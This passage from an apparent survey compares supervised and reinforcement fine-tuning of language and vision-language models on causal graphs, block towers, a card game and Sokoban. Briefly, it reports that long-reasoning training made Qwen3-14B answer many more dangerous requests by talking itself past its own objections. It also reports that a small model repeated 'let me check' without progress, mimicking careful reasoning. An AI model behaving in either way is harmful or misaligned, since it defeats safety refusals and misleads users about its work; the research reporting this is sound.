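RL training on association questions raised accuracy on intervention questions by more than 36 points, almost as much as training on intervention questions did. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, with the RL model trained on interventions scoring 39.7 percent on associations, compared with 57.4 percent for the model trained on associations. Observing a variable also changes what we should believe about its causes, but intervening on it does not, so a model trained only on interventions gets no practice in reasoning from effects back to causes.

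Reasoning steps explain part of RL's advantage over SFT. Adding them to SFT closed about a third of the gap for the model trained on associations and tested on interventions. When the training and test tasks were swapped, SFT with reasoning did slightly better than RL. RL kept a clear lead in the other rows, possibly because it trains on new attempts as the model improves rather than on a fixed set from the original model.

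Much of what transferred was probably skill in calculation, which helps with every level of question. Lu and colleagues had another language model, o4-mini, check samples of 80 solutions. After RL training of the 7B model, the share of solutions to intervention questions with an error in applying probability or causal rules fell from 40 to 16 percent. The trained models were also more likely to sum over a few variables at a time instead of writing out one large sum. The high scores on interventions are also weaker evidence that the models could distinguish setting a variable from observing it, because the two give the same answer in some graphs, such as those where the variable has no causes.

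### The dependence on earlier ability

RL helped only when the model could already solve some of the problems. Before training, the 3B model's solutions usually attempted the calculation but seldom got it right. RL raised the share of its solutions to intervention questions that made no attempt at the necessary sums from 36 to 80 percent. When trained and tested on interventions, the model reached 50.0 percent accuracy, below the SFT model's 56.4 percent, and it had no consistent advantage across levels.

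The 32B model scored 89.4 percent on interventions before any fine-tuning when it could reason first, compared with 69.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning on direct answers. Reinforcement learning on association questions raised the 89.4 percent to 97.5 percent, so pre-training and the ability to reason at length accounted for most of the final score.

None of the methods worked on the counterfactual questions, where the best 32B models got only about 18 percent right. The standard way to answer them is to make a second copy of the graph for the imagined world and let both copies share the same random influences. Lu and colleagues saw no attempt at this in the solutions they read, so RL had no successful attempts to reinforce. Describing the approach in the prompt barely helped. On simpler counterfactuals, with three or four variables and no chance involved, the 32B model scored 99.0 percent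 before training and 99.7 percent after RL.

### Supplying the method in the prompt

Models can also do much better on Corr2Cause without fine-tuning if the prompt guides them through the problem. In *Structured Thinking Matters*, Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025) had the reasoning model Qwen3-32B write the correlations as a graph before judging the claim. Its F1 score rose from 32.71 to 48.26. Most of the gain came from recall, which almost doubled, while accuracy stayed at about 78 percent.

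Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, gave models a standard procedure for the whole task, the PC algorithm, which Jin and colleagues had also used as the basis for their dataset. It has four steps:

1. Start with a line between every pair of variables, and remove the line if the two are independent, either outright or given some of the others.
2. Find the colliders. If A and B each have a line to C but not to each other, and are independent without taking C into account, draw both arrows towards C.
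3. Add any further arrows needed to avoid loops or extra colliders.
4. Check whether the claim is true of every graph that is still possible.

They tried putting all four steps in one prompt, and also tried giving each step its own prompt, with a simple program to pass the results from one step to the next.

| Model | One prompt | Four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 66.28 | 83.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.57 | 79.83 |

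With four prompts, o3-mini came within 11 points of the best fine-tuned model on the ordinary test and scored well above it on the altered ones. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar had not trained o3-mini on the dataset's particular letters and phrases, so it had less chance to learn to depend on them. But the dataset has been public since 2023, and parts of it may be in newer models' pre-training data. The prompts supplied the theory, so these scores measure how well a model can follow the rules of causal inference, which is easier than learning them from examples.

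Both models date from early 2025, and current ones are probably better at this. *CausalDS* (2026), a causal reasoning benchmark for data science agents, reports pass rates of 96.1 and 90.4 percent for GPT-6 in two sets of results, compared with 81.0 and 69.0 percent for the older GPT-5.5. Its tasks differ from Corr2Cause's, so scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

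## Vision language models taught to judge block towers

A model that looks at a picture of a block tower has to work out what is resting on what before it can apply any rule, whereas Lu and colleagues gave their models a written causal graph. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned vision language models (VLMs) on two questions about blocks in *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition*, the published version of *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*. Answering one question requires the ability to answer the other, so a model that had learned why towers fall should have improved on both.

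### Two questions about blocks

The model has to predict whether a tower of cubes in a picture will fall. A physics simulator generated the pictures and the correct answers. Each picture shows a tower of two to seven coloured cubes in a plain grey room, with one cube on each level. The cubes have random sizes, colours, rotations and offsets. Taller towers have smaller offsets, so that about half the towers fall at every height.

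The pyramids have 3, 6, 10 or 15 cubes, and each row has one cube fewer than the row below. One cube, never the top one, is red. The model has to predict whether any other cube would fall if the red one were not there. The pyramid in the picture is standing, so this is a counterfactual question.

The smallest pyramid shows how the two questions are connected. Two blocks stand side by side and a third rests on both. The red block is never on top, so it must be one of the bottom two. Without it, the top block rests only on the other bottom block, forming a two-block tower. The answer therefore depends on whether a tower with that offset would stand.

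Schulze Buschoff and colleagues used two sizes of the model Qwen2-VL, with about 2 billion and 7 billion weights. They trained low-rank adapters of rank 16 in both the part that processes pictures and the part that produces text. Each model made ten passes through 10,000 pictures. They trained some models on towers of two to four blocks and others on towers of five to seven. For pyramids, they trained some models on small ones (3 and 6 blocks) and others on large ones (10 and 15 blocks).

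They scored each answer by comparing the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No", so a model could not lose marks for replying in the wrong format. Wrongly formatted replies were a problem in the group's later experiment with moving blocks.

### New towers and taller ones

Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as guessing. Afterwards, the 7B models got between 61 and 91 percent of new pictures right, depending on the task and the number of blocks. Models of both sizes that had trained on towers of two to four blocks scored between 68 and 83 percent on such towers.

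People find these questions difficult too. A hundred people judged 120 of the towers and averaged 63 percent accuracy. They did best on towers of three blocks, at 71 percent, and worst on towers of seven, at 56 percent. Another hundred people averaged 72 percent on 80 pyramids. On towers of two to four blocks, people averaged about 67 percent, slightly below even the lowest score of the models trained on such towers. But people could answer both questions without training on thousands of examples of either.

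When the models trained on small towers were tested on taller ones, their accuracy fell as blocks were added but stayed above the original model's. Taller towers are harder for everyone to judge, so this fall is not good evidence of a shortcut. The models trained on towers of five to seven blocks did no better on towers of that size than the models trained on small towers.

Success on taller towers is also weaker evidence of a theory than it might seem. A tower of uniform blocks stands if, at every level, the centre of mass of everything above lies over the block below. Suppose three equal cubes, each one unit wide, are stacked so that each sits 0.4 units to the right of the one beneath it. Each of the upper two cubes has its centre over the cube directly below, but their combined centre of mass is 0.6 units to the right of the bottom cube's centre, past its edge, so the tower falls.

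A model that checked only whether a block overhangs by more than half its width would be right about two-block towers of this kind but wrong about the staircase. It could still do better than guessing on taller towers, because large overhangs make them less stable too. A test made up of staircases like this one could distinguish this shortcut from an imprecise version of the real rule, which is hard to do using accuracy on random towers.

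### Photographs of real towers

The next test used 100 photographs of real towers from *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example* (Lerer, Gross and Fergus, 2016), which introduced PhysNet. Lerer and colleagues painted four wooden cubes red, green, blue and yellow and stacked them in front of a white bedsheet. They held a pole against the top block, quickly lifted the pole away and filmed what happened. They recorded 493 towers, about half of them stable.

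*Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2023) reports that people got 65.6 percent of the 100 photographs right, while GPT-4V, one of the best VLMs of the time, did only slightly better than chance without fine-tuning.

On photographs, the 7B model trained on simulated towers of two to four blocks did better than chance only for four-block towers. The question and the number of blocks were the same as in training, so the pictures' new look seems to have caused much of the difficulty. Some fine-tuned models scored below chance for towers of some heights. There also seemed to be a trade-off, since models that did well on small simulated towers did badly on photographs of two- and three-block towers.

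However, the test has only 100 photographs. If they have the same mix of heights as the full collection, about 23 show two-block towers, 28 show three-block towers, and nearly half show four-block towers. On 23 photographs, the score of a model that guesses would typically vary by about 10 percentage points either way. Better-than-chance performance would be easier to detect on the four-block towers because there are more of them.

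The photographed towers also differ from the simulated ones in more than appearance. Lerer and colleagues did not try to match the physical properties of the wooden blocks to those of the simulated blocks, and the wooden blocks had small manufacturing flaws. This is probably why their networks tended to predict that real towers would stand when they actually fell. A model with a good theory of ideal cubes could make the same mistake.

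Even so, those older networks transferred better. Lerer and colleagues fine-tuned image networks pre-trained on ImageNet, and the best scored 69.0 percent on the photographs, with nearly the same accuracy at all three heights. They trained on about 168,000 simulated towers and randomly varied the camera position, background and lighting, which would have made many surface cues unreliable. The vision language models trained on far fewer pictures, all set in a plain grey room without such variation. The two studies also differ in which weights they trained, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

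The best network scored 86.5 percent on new simulated towers both with and without ImageNet pre-training. On photographs, the version without pre-training scored 59.2 percent, almost 10 points lower than the pre-trained version. The features that worked on photographs seem to have come largely from pre-training rather than fine-tuning.

### From towers to pyramids and back

No model trained on only one of the two questions did well on the other, but this failure means something different depending on which question the model was trained on.

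A model trained on towers might have learned why they fall and still be unable to imagine a pyramid without its red block. It also had no training in finding the red block or working out which blocks it supports. So it may have failed despite having a theory of towers, although not the flexible kind that people seem to have.

Transfer from pyramids to towers is the more informative test. A model that answers the pyramid question by predicting whether the remaining blocks would stand should also be able to judge a tower. The models trained on pyramids could not, so they probably used some other method, perhaps relying on the position of the red block or the gaps around it. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues do not identify a particular cue.

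Results on pyramids of different sizes weakly support the same conclusion. Models trained on pyramids usually did about as well on new sizes as on familiar ones. But those trained on pyramids of 10 and 15 blocks did slightly worse on three-block pyramids, where the answer depends most directly on whether a two-block tower would stand.

It is hard to predict which tasks will transfer to each other. *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (Sachdeva, Uppal and Java, 2025) fine-tuned three VLMs on one perception task at a time, such as counting objects or estimating depth, and tested them on others from a set of 13. Training on one task made the models better at some of the other tasks and worse at others. A single pair of tasks, such as towers and pyramids, is therefore a small sample of what fine-tuning might transfer.

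### Training on human judgments

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also trained a model on people's predictions instead of the actual outcomes. They collected one person's answer as the training label for each of the 10,000 pictures of small towers. Only 63.5 percent of these labels were correct.

To compare the models' judgments with people's, they used Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two judges are right and wrong about the same items after allowing for chance. If the judges are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong should be

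c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If the actual share is c_obs, then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose a model is right about 80 percent of towers and a person about 65 percent. By chance, both would be right about 52 percent of the towers and both wrong about 7 percent, so they would agree on 59 percent. If they actually agree on 66 percent, κ is (0.66 − 0.59)/(1 − 0.59), or about 0.17. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means they are right and wrong about exactly the same towers.

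The table gives the average kappa between each 7B model and the people who judged the same pictures.

| Model trained on | Simulated towers | Photographs | Pyramids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether towers of 2–4 blocks fell | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| People's answers about those towers | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| The right answers for pyramids of 3 and 6 blocks | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.42 |

As expected, training on people's answers brought the model closer to people on simulated towers. Nearly all of this agreement carried over to the photographs, where its agreement with people was 0.31 (kappa), compared with 0.10 for the model trained on the right answers. The model trained on people's answers was also better at predicting which of the real towers would fall. On simulated towers, it was only slightly less accurate than the model trained on the right answers, despite the wrong labels in its training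 data.

One possible explanation is that people judge towers by features visible in any picture of blocks, such as a large overhang, and their answers taught the model to use the same features. Training on the right answers may also teach a model to rely on precise cues that exist only in the simulator's pictures. People's answers don't follow those cues closely, so training on those answers would teach this less. Random errors in the labels could have a similar effect without any human insight. Training another model on the right answers, with 36.5 percent of them flipped at random, would help separate these explanations.

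What the model learned from people's answers about towers did not help it judge pyramids, where its kappa was −0.01. People presumably judged the towers using an understanding that also lets them judge pyramids, but the model received only their answers.

A model can have a high kappa without reasoning as people do. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), which adapted the measure for comparing people with neural networks, explains that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for two judges to be using the same strategy. Two sorting algorithms, for example, can produce the same list by different steps. The model trained on pyramids, without any human answers, had the highest kappa in the table (0.42), but its agreement with people disappeared on towers.

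### Training on both tasks

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also trained some models on both tasks, using 5,000 towers and 5,000 pyramids to keep the total at 10,000 pictures. These models did well on both tasks, and only slightly worse on each than models trained on that task alone. Their adapters were no larger, so a lack of capacity can't explain the earlier failures.

This leaves open whether the models learned one rule for both tasks or a separate rule for each. The two tasks use different-looking pictures and differently worded questions, so either difference could easily determine which of two rules a model applies. The small loss from halving the number of pictures per task is consistent with both possibilities. A shared rule would make up for the missing pictures, but 5,000 might also have been enough to learn each task separately.

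The photographs provide some evidence for a shared component. Models trained on both tasks were more accurate on the photographs than models trained on one, though still not at every height, and their judgments agreed more with people's. But the shared component could be visual. Seeing blocks in two kinds of arrangement might make a model better at finding their edges and judging distances without changing how it decides what will fall.

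A better test would be a third task that requires the same rule but has no familiar question or arrangement. In later work on building towers, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained a model on two tasks in succession. It could do both, but not a third task that combined elements of each. This suggests that the model learned a separate rule for each task, although the tasks and training method differed from those in the earlier work.

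The published summary of the tower and pyramid study limits its negative conclusion to "task-specific fine-tuning", while the earlier version applied it to "fine-tuning" in general. The change reflects the success of joint training. The narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, because training on just two tasks together improved results on photographs, and the effect of training on many more is unknown.

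### Seeing the tower and knowing whether it will fall

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues give several reasons for caution about their results. Both models were small, and larger ones might transfer better. They used only one setting for the adapters, and different settings, more data or more varied data might have changed the outcome. They add that the tasks mix perception with physical reasoning. A model has to find the blocks, estimate distances and infer solid shapes from a flat picture, and also account for gravity, mass and friction. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show whether perception or physical reasoning failed. They suggest separating the two by giving models the relevant information in symbolic form.

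In *Physics Context Builders* (2025), Balazadeh, Ataei and colleagues took a similar approach. They made simulated pictures of stacked objects in three shapes and asked descriptive questions, such as how many objects there were or which object was above another, and stability questions about whether the tower or a particular object would stay still.

They fine-tuned PaliGemma, a VLM with 3 billion weights, using low-rank adapters. Training on both kinds of question raised its accuracy on the stability of whole towers from 39.1 to 87.6 percent. Training only on descriptive questions, such as naming and counting the objects, raised every descriptive score to 100 percent but left the stability scores unchanged. The model may still have been unable to see the offsets between objects precisely enough to judge stability, because none of the descriptive questions required that.

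Training a model only to judge tower stability raised its accuracy on that task to 86.5 percent. Its accuracy at identifying the object above or below another, which it had not been trained to do, also rose from 8.5 to 41.2 percent, so some skill carried over.

The evidence for transfer to real pictures is thin, although Balazadeh and colleagues describe it as successful. The model scored 65 percent on the stability of 20 real towers both with and without fine-tuning. Thirteen of the towers were stable, so a model that always answered "stable" would also score 65 percent. The fine-tuned model had a higher F1 score than the version without fine-tuning (64.4 compared with 51.2), which suggests that it wasn't just answering "stable" every time. But with only 20 pictures, each answer changes the accuracy by 5 percentage points.

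They mainly proposed leaving the large model unchanged and giving it a better description of the scene. They fine-tuned PaliGemma to write these descriptions from pictures, using the simulator's records as training data. The large model then received the description with the picture and the question. The table gives accuracy in judging the stability of simulated towers.

| Model | Picture only | Picture and description |
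|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.6% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5% | 84.9% |

All three models date from 2024, and nobody had trained them on these towers. They gained 24 to 32 points from the descriptions, which suggests that much of their difficulty was in extracting the right information from the picture. *Caption This, Reason That* reports that VLMs that struggled with visual reasoning also improved markedly when they reasoned over captions they had written themselves.

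The three models also ended within half a point of one another, despite starting up to 7 points apart. Their accuracy probably depended mainly on how good the descriptions were, and the remaining reasoning may have been easy.

Descriptions helped much less with counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened without a particular object. On CLEVRER, a set of simulated videos of colliding objects, descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions from 18.7 to 28.2 percent and GPT-4o mini's from 15.6 to 17.3 percent. Answering them takes more than knowing what happened in the video. PaliGemma reached 68.4 percent after Balazadeh and colleagues fine-tuned it directly on CLEVRER's questions. But they tested it on videos like those in its training data, where a shortcut could also work.

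### A collision that never happened

A model can even do well on hypothetical questions about a scene while getting the scene itself wrong. In *CausalPool*, Cui (2025) used a pool-table simulator to make 16,384 short videos of a single moving ball. Some questions asked what happened, and others what would have happened if the ball had started with a different position or velocity. Cui fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3-VL-4B, a VLM with about 4 billion weights, on each kind of question. Guessing would score 25 percent.

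| Training | What happened | What would have happened |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | about 38% | about 27% |
| Only on what happened | 84% | 38% |
| Only on what would have happened | 45% | 70% |

Cui had expected training on hypothetical questions to also improve the model's descriptions. The effect of doubling a ball's speed depends on where the ball was and how it was moving, so answering correctly requires information from the video. But this training improved the descriptive score by only about 7 points. In one example, the model wrongly reported that the ball had hit a wall, then correctly predicted what would have happened if the ball's velocity had been reversed.

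Cui concludes that the model had learned to answer hypothetical questions from their wording, largely without using the video. That would be a shortcut much like relying on the hypothesis alone in natural language inference. The single example can't establish this, because a model that is right 70 percent of the time and one that is right 45 percent will often give such a pair of answers by chance. The scores are better evidence, but they also fit a model that used the ball's motion and had never learned to describe it.

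Asking the hypothetical questions without the video would help here, just as the same kind of test exposed the clues in SNLI. If accuracy stayed near 70 percent, the model must have been working from the words alone. If it fell to about 25 percent, the video had been essential, and the imaginary collision would mean the model had failed to report what it used.

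## A card game and the dispute over supervised and reinforcement training

The models that judged towers and pyramids learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so their failures may be due to that method rather than to fine-tuning in general. In January 2025 Chu and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) and concluded that "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", a phrase that caught on. Much of their evidence comes from a card game where the player combines four cards to make 24. Later experiments with the same game traced most of SFT's failure to its training data, which had one fixed set of instructions and no reasoning steps.

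### One hand under two rules

The player must use each card's value once, with any of the four arithmetic operations. The face cards (jack, queen and king) count as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always states which values apply. Take the hand ace, 3, king, 6, where the ace counts as 1:

- **King worth 10:** 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24
- **King worth 13:** (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24

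Putting 13 into the first formula gives 33, so the player has to find a new solution.

Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a vision language model with about 11 billion weights. They first trained it with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The replies in the SFT data listed the cards, their values and a formula. In RL, a program checked the model's formula, rewarded the model if the formula made 24, and otherwise let it try again, for up to five attempts in total.

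The experiments also included a version with pictures of the cards, and a navigation task in which the model follows written directions through real city streets. In training, the model answered with compass directions such as "northwest", but in the test it had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Two further tests changed only what the model saw, replacing black cards with red ones and New York with other cities.

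| Transfer test | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game in pictures, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new direction words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation in pictures, new direction words | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card game in pictures, red cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation in pictures, other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

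RL did better in every row, but some rows are better evidence than others. The test in other cities had only 18 routes, so SFT's loss there was one route (from three to two), while RL's gain was eleven. In the picture version of the card game, SFT never got much above 30 percent even with the card values used in training, whatever learning rate Chu and colleagues tried. Since SFT had not learned the original task, this result doesn't provide much evidence about transfer.

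RL's gains with new card values were small and depended on the retries. In a separate comparison, RL raised the score by 5.99 percentage points when the model had ten attempts per hand and by 0.48 points when it had one.

SFT's largest losses came in navigation, where the model mostly seems to have kept using the vocabulary from its training. In one example, the directions read "Turn right to face northwest" and the prompt allowed "right" but no compass directions. A heavily trained model answered "northwest", which described the correct turn but was not an allowed answer.

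Chu and colleagues tested whether better SFT data would help by training on examples that included mistakes and the checker's responses. They saw the same decline and concluded that SFT itself was the problem. But those examples varied only the attempts, and the face cards were still always worth 10.

### Few new hands

The ordinary test in this game is unusually weak. If we ignore suits and order, a deck has only 1,820 different four-card hands. Counting all face cards as 10 reduces these to 715 different sets of numbers, some of which can't make 24. Chu and colleagues' training set has 800,000 examples, so nearly every hand in the ordinary test will have appeared in training many times.

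A model could therefore do well by remembering which formula goes with which numbers. Success on new examples ruled out pure memorisation in most of the earlier cases, but it does not here, so the word "memorizes" may be more accurate for this game than for the other tasks.

### Skill lost during long training

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, repeated the text version of the game and tested the model at many points during SFT. Llama's score with the new card values peaked early, at checkpoint 140, and then declined, while its score with the trained values kept rising. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that the same model's score with the new values was 17.5 percent at its peak and 9.0 percent after full SFT.

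The model had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50, so Jin and colleagues attribute the gain between checkpoints 50 and 140 mainly to better arithmetic. SFT taught the model something that transferred, and further SFT then removed it.

When they started RL from different checkpoints, it raised the new-value score only from those between 420 and 1,200, and the score rarely exceeded SFT's earlier peak. At those checkpoints, the model solved roughly 40 to 80 percent of hands with the trained values, which gave RL both successes and failures to learn from. They propose "SFT forgets, RL recovers" as a better summary. Stopping SFT at its peak would avoid the decline, but neither the training loss nor the ordinary test shows where the peak is.

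One reason for the decline may be that most hands have several solutions. For the hand above, (10 × 3 − 6) ÷ 1 and 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 both equal 24. SFT makes the formula in the training data more likely and the others less likely, whereas RL rewards any formula that works.

Jin and colleagues also looked for the changes in the model's weights behind the decline. Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into a set of directions and a strength for each. Resetting the strengths to their values at the peak hardly changed the scores. Resetting some of the directions restored much of Llama's performance with the new card values, though it had less effect on a Qwen model. SFT seems to cause the forgetting by rotating these directions, but this doesn't explain why training rotates them.

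### New instructions and new arithmetic

In October 2025, Lin and colleagues tested whether SFT models were ignoring the instructions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 of Chu and colleagues' examples. They then gave the models prompts that stated new card values, but scored the answers using the old ones. Llama scored 68 percent on this "fake" test and 71 percent on the ordinary one. Since the card values never changed in training, Llama had learned to disregard the sentence that stated them. Qwen scored only 1 percent on the fake test, so ignoring the stated values does not explain its failures.

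They then varied the values of the face cards during training. This should help if the model's only problem is that it ignores the instructions. But the new values in Chu and colleagues' test also change the arithmetic, because no card in training was worth more than 10. Lin and colleagues separated the two changes by adding tests in which every face card is worth 5, 7 or 12. The same hand, ace, 3, king, 6, illustrates the difference:

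| King's value | A solution | Could the same numbers appear in training? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 × 6 + 5 + 1 | yes, as ace, 3, 5, 6 |
| 7 | 3 × 6 + 7 − 1 | yes, as ace, 3, 7, 6 |
| 12 | 12 × 6 ÷ 3 × 1 | no |
| 13 | (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 | no |

Making a king worth 5 changes only the instruction, because a model that reads it correctly still faces a familiar set of numbers. Making a king worth 13 also gives the model numbers for which it can't have memorised a formula.

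Their second remedy was to train on worked reasoning steps instead of answers alone. The table gives Llama's results.

| Training | Trained values | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Includes a number from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 82% | 64% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| SFT with reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 80% | 18% |
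| SFT with reasoning, varied prompts | 97% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 23% |
| RL | 92% | 87% | 76% | 65% | 37% |

Varied prompts fixed the failure to follow instructions, but they hardly helped with numbers above 10. Qwen showed the same pattern, scoring 71 percent when face cards were worth 5, but 7 percent when they were worth 11, 12 and 13. We would expect this from a model that recalls formulas for familiar numbers. Training with reasoning raised the score on the larger values to 86 percent for both models, even with fixed prompts. A model that writes out its reasoning can try combinations and check each result, which works for any numbers.

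So the changed card values in the original test are both a new instruction and a fair test of whether the model has a general method for playing the game. They are only a modest test of theory, though, because language models learn to add and multiply in pre-training. Adding a fifth card is a harder test because it greatly increases the number of combinations, and no method scored above 37 percent on it.

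Varied prompts mattered more in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After supervised fine-tuning on answers alone, Qwen scored 98 percent, but it scored zero when Lin and colleagues renamed the four moves. Training on varied names raised this to between 84 and 92 percent. Adding reasoning to the training data without varying the names gave between 22 and 80 percent, depending on the new names. On larger grids with two boxes, Qwen scored 19 percent after training on answers alone, 40 percent after training with both varied names and reasoning, and 10 percent after reinforcement learning.

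Lin and colleagues also tried keeping the weights close to the original ones, as Utama and colleagues did for sentence pairs. This raised Llama's score with face cards worth 5 to at most 18 percent. At the setting that produced that score, its score with the card values used in training fell from 71 to 34 percent.

They conclude that SFT with the right data matches or surpasses RL, but their RL baseline was not always strong. In Sokoban, Llama reached only 43 percent on the trained task after RL, so beating that score is weak evidence for their conclusion. The worked reasoning in the SFT data came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which they had first fine-tuned by RL on each task. They kept only its correct solutions, so the SFT models were imitating the successful outputs of an RL-trained model.

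Reasoning may also explain why RL did much better here than in the original study. With face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, the RL models of Lin and colleagues scored 76 and 80 percent, compared with 15 percent for Chu and colleagues' model. The two studies used different models and scoring, but Lin's models could also reason at length before answering, while Chu's gave little more than the card values and a formula.

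### Training time, data and the original model

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues asked when SFT with long reasoning carries over to other subjects. They fine-tuned several models on 20,480 mathematics problems, with solutions written by the larger model Qwen3-32B. They kept only solutions with correct answers.

During SFT on mathematics, Qwen3-14B's scores on other skills fell at first and then rose above their starting point. On a programming test, its score fell from 37.5 percent before fine-tuning to 14.8 percent after 20 training steps, then rose to 55.1 percent after 640. On graduate-level science questions, it fell from 41.8 to 28.3 percent and then rose to 63.3 percent. Someone who stopped after 20 steps would have concluded that SFT on mathematics damages other skills.

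This is the reverse of what Jin and colleagues saw in the card game, where transfer rose first and then fell. The difference may come from what the models had to learn. Short answers are quick to fit, and further training on them only makes a model more specialised. Long reasoning takes longer to learn, and Ren and colleagues' models went through a stage of writing very long, unproductive answers. Even this kind of training eventually did harm when Ren and colleagues combined a high, constant learning rate with 16 passes through the data.

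The content of the examples mattered less than one might expect. Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B on Countdown, a game similar to the card game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The next table compares training on Countdown with training on three kinds of mathematics data.

| Training data for Qwen3-14B | Mathematics (MATH500) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Programming |
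|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 82.4% | 17.0% | 40.3% |
| Short human-written solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 14.0% | 20.4% |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 91.5% | 41.7% | 43.8% |

Training on Countdown, a number game, made the model better at solving mathematics problems than training on real mathematics without the reasoning did. Countdown contains little mathematical knowledge, so the model probably carried over the habit of trying an approach, checking it and going back.

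That habit seems to depend on what the model already knows. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, improved by less than one point on either mathematics test after training on Countdown. Among the Qwen3 models trained on mathematics, the smallest, with 1.7 billion weights, gained little or nothing on most tests. It repeated phrases like "let me check" without making progress, a shortcut that copied the look of careful reasoning.

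The transferred habit also reduced safety. After training on long reasoning, Qwen3-14B gave harmful answers to 53.7 percent of a set of dangerous requests, up from 20.0 percent. Without the long reasoning, the figure was 23.3 percent. The model often generated objections and then overrode them, for example by treating a request as educational.

Ren and colleagues compared SFT with RL on the same problems and for the same number of training steps. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, with 66.0 percent against 19.7 percent on competition mathematics. They caution against ranking the two methods in general, because the total computation differed. SFT also had the advantage of training on answers from a model more than twice the size, while the RL model learned only from its own attempts.

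### Equal numbers of attempts

RL usually gives a model more data than SFT does. The model may attempt each problem eight times in RL, while in SFT it typically sees one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues corrected for this in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks, where RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

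The SFT solutions came from two sources, the larger model Qwen3-14B and the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B itself. With one correct solution per problem, both SFT models did about as well as the RL-trained model on mathematics but worse on the other tasks. Solutions from the RL-trained model transferred better than those from the larger one, and a mixture with 70 percent from the RL-trained model transferred best.

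Increasing the number of correct solutions to about 39,000, as many as RL had found, nearly closed the gap. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match RL's total, closed it. With this larger dataset, a mixture of 90 percent from the RL-trained model and 10 percent from Qwen3-14B did better than RL.

Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers help because many of them contain correct intermediate steps. They also found that the larger datasets included more of the rarely used solution methods, which the fine-tuned models then used more often on other tasks. This evidence depends on the labels of another language model, which sorted the solutions into 138 methods.

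A proof about a one-layer transformer supports the idea. In the proof, each question has K correct answers, and each answer has its own cue in the prompt. SFT learns the answers in proportion to how often they appear in the training data, while RL learns to favour all correct answers equally. When a test prompt contains only one of the cues, RL almost always gives the right answer if K is large. SFT is also almost always right if that answer made up at least 1/log K of the training answers for its question, but it is right at most half the time if the share was 1/K or less. For K = 100, those thresholds are about 22 and 1 percent. The proof assumes that pre-training has already linked every cue to its answer, so neither method has to learn those links.

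Part of the measured transfer may come from how the models format their answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, Hou and colleagues report 9.2 percent for the original model and 45.7 percent after RL, but Ren and colleagues measured 34.8 percent for the same original model. One SFT model scored 1.1 percent, far below chance, so the scoring program probably failed to find an answer in most of its replies. MMLU-Pro accounts for about 3 of the 10 points that RL added to the average.

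### What remains of RL's advantage

These experiments contradict the claim that SFT can only memorise. In the card game, reasoning steps made the largest difference. With fixed prompts and SFT throughout, adding them raised Llama's score on the original test from 0 to 86 percent. Once both the SFT and RL models could reason, their scores differed by about 10 points. Varied prompts were necessary in Sokoban but much less so in the card game. In the causal-graph experiments of Lu and colleagues, however, reasoning steps accounted for only part of RL's lead over SFT.

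RL does have an advantage in its training data, because it generates many solutions suited to the model's current ability. Hou and colleagues' best SFT data came mostly from a model already trained with RL. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) describes a way to get some of this benefit without RL, by leaving SFT unchanged and making its training data more like the model's own output.

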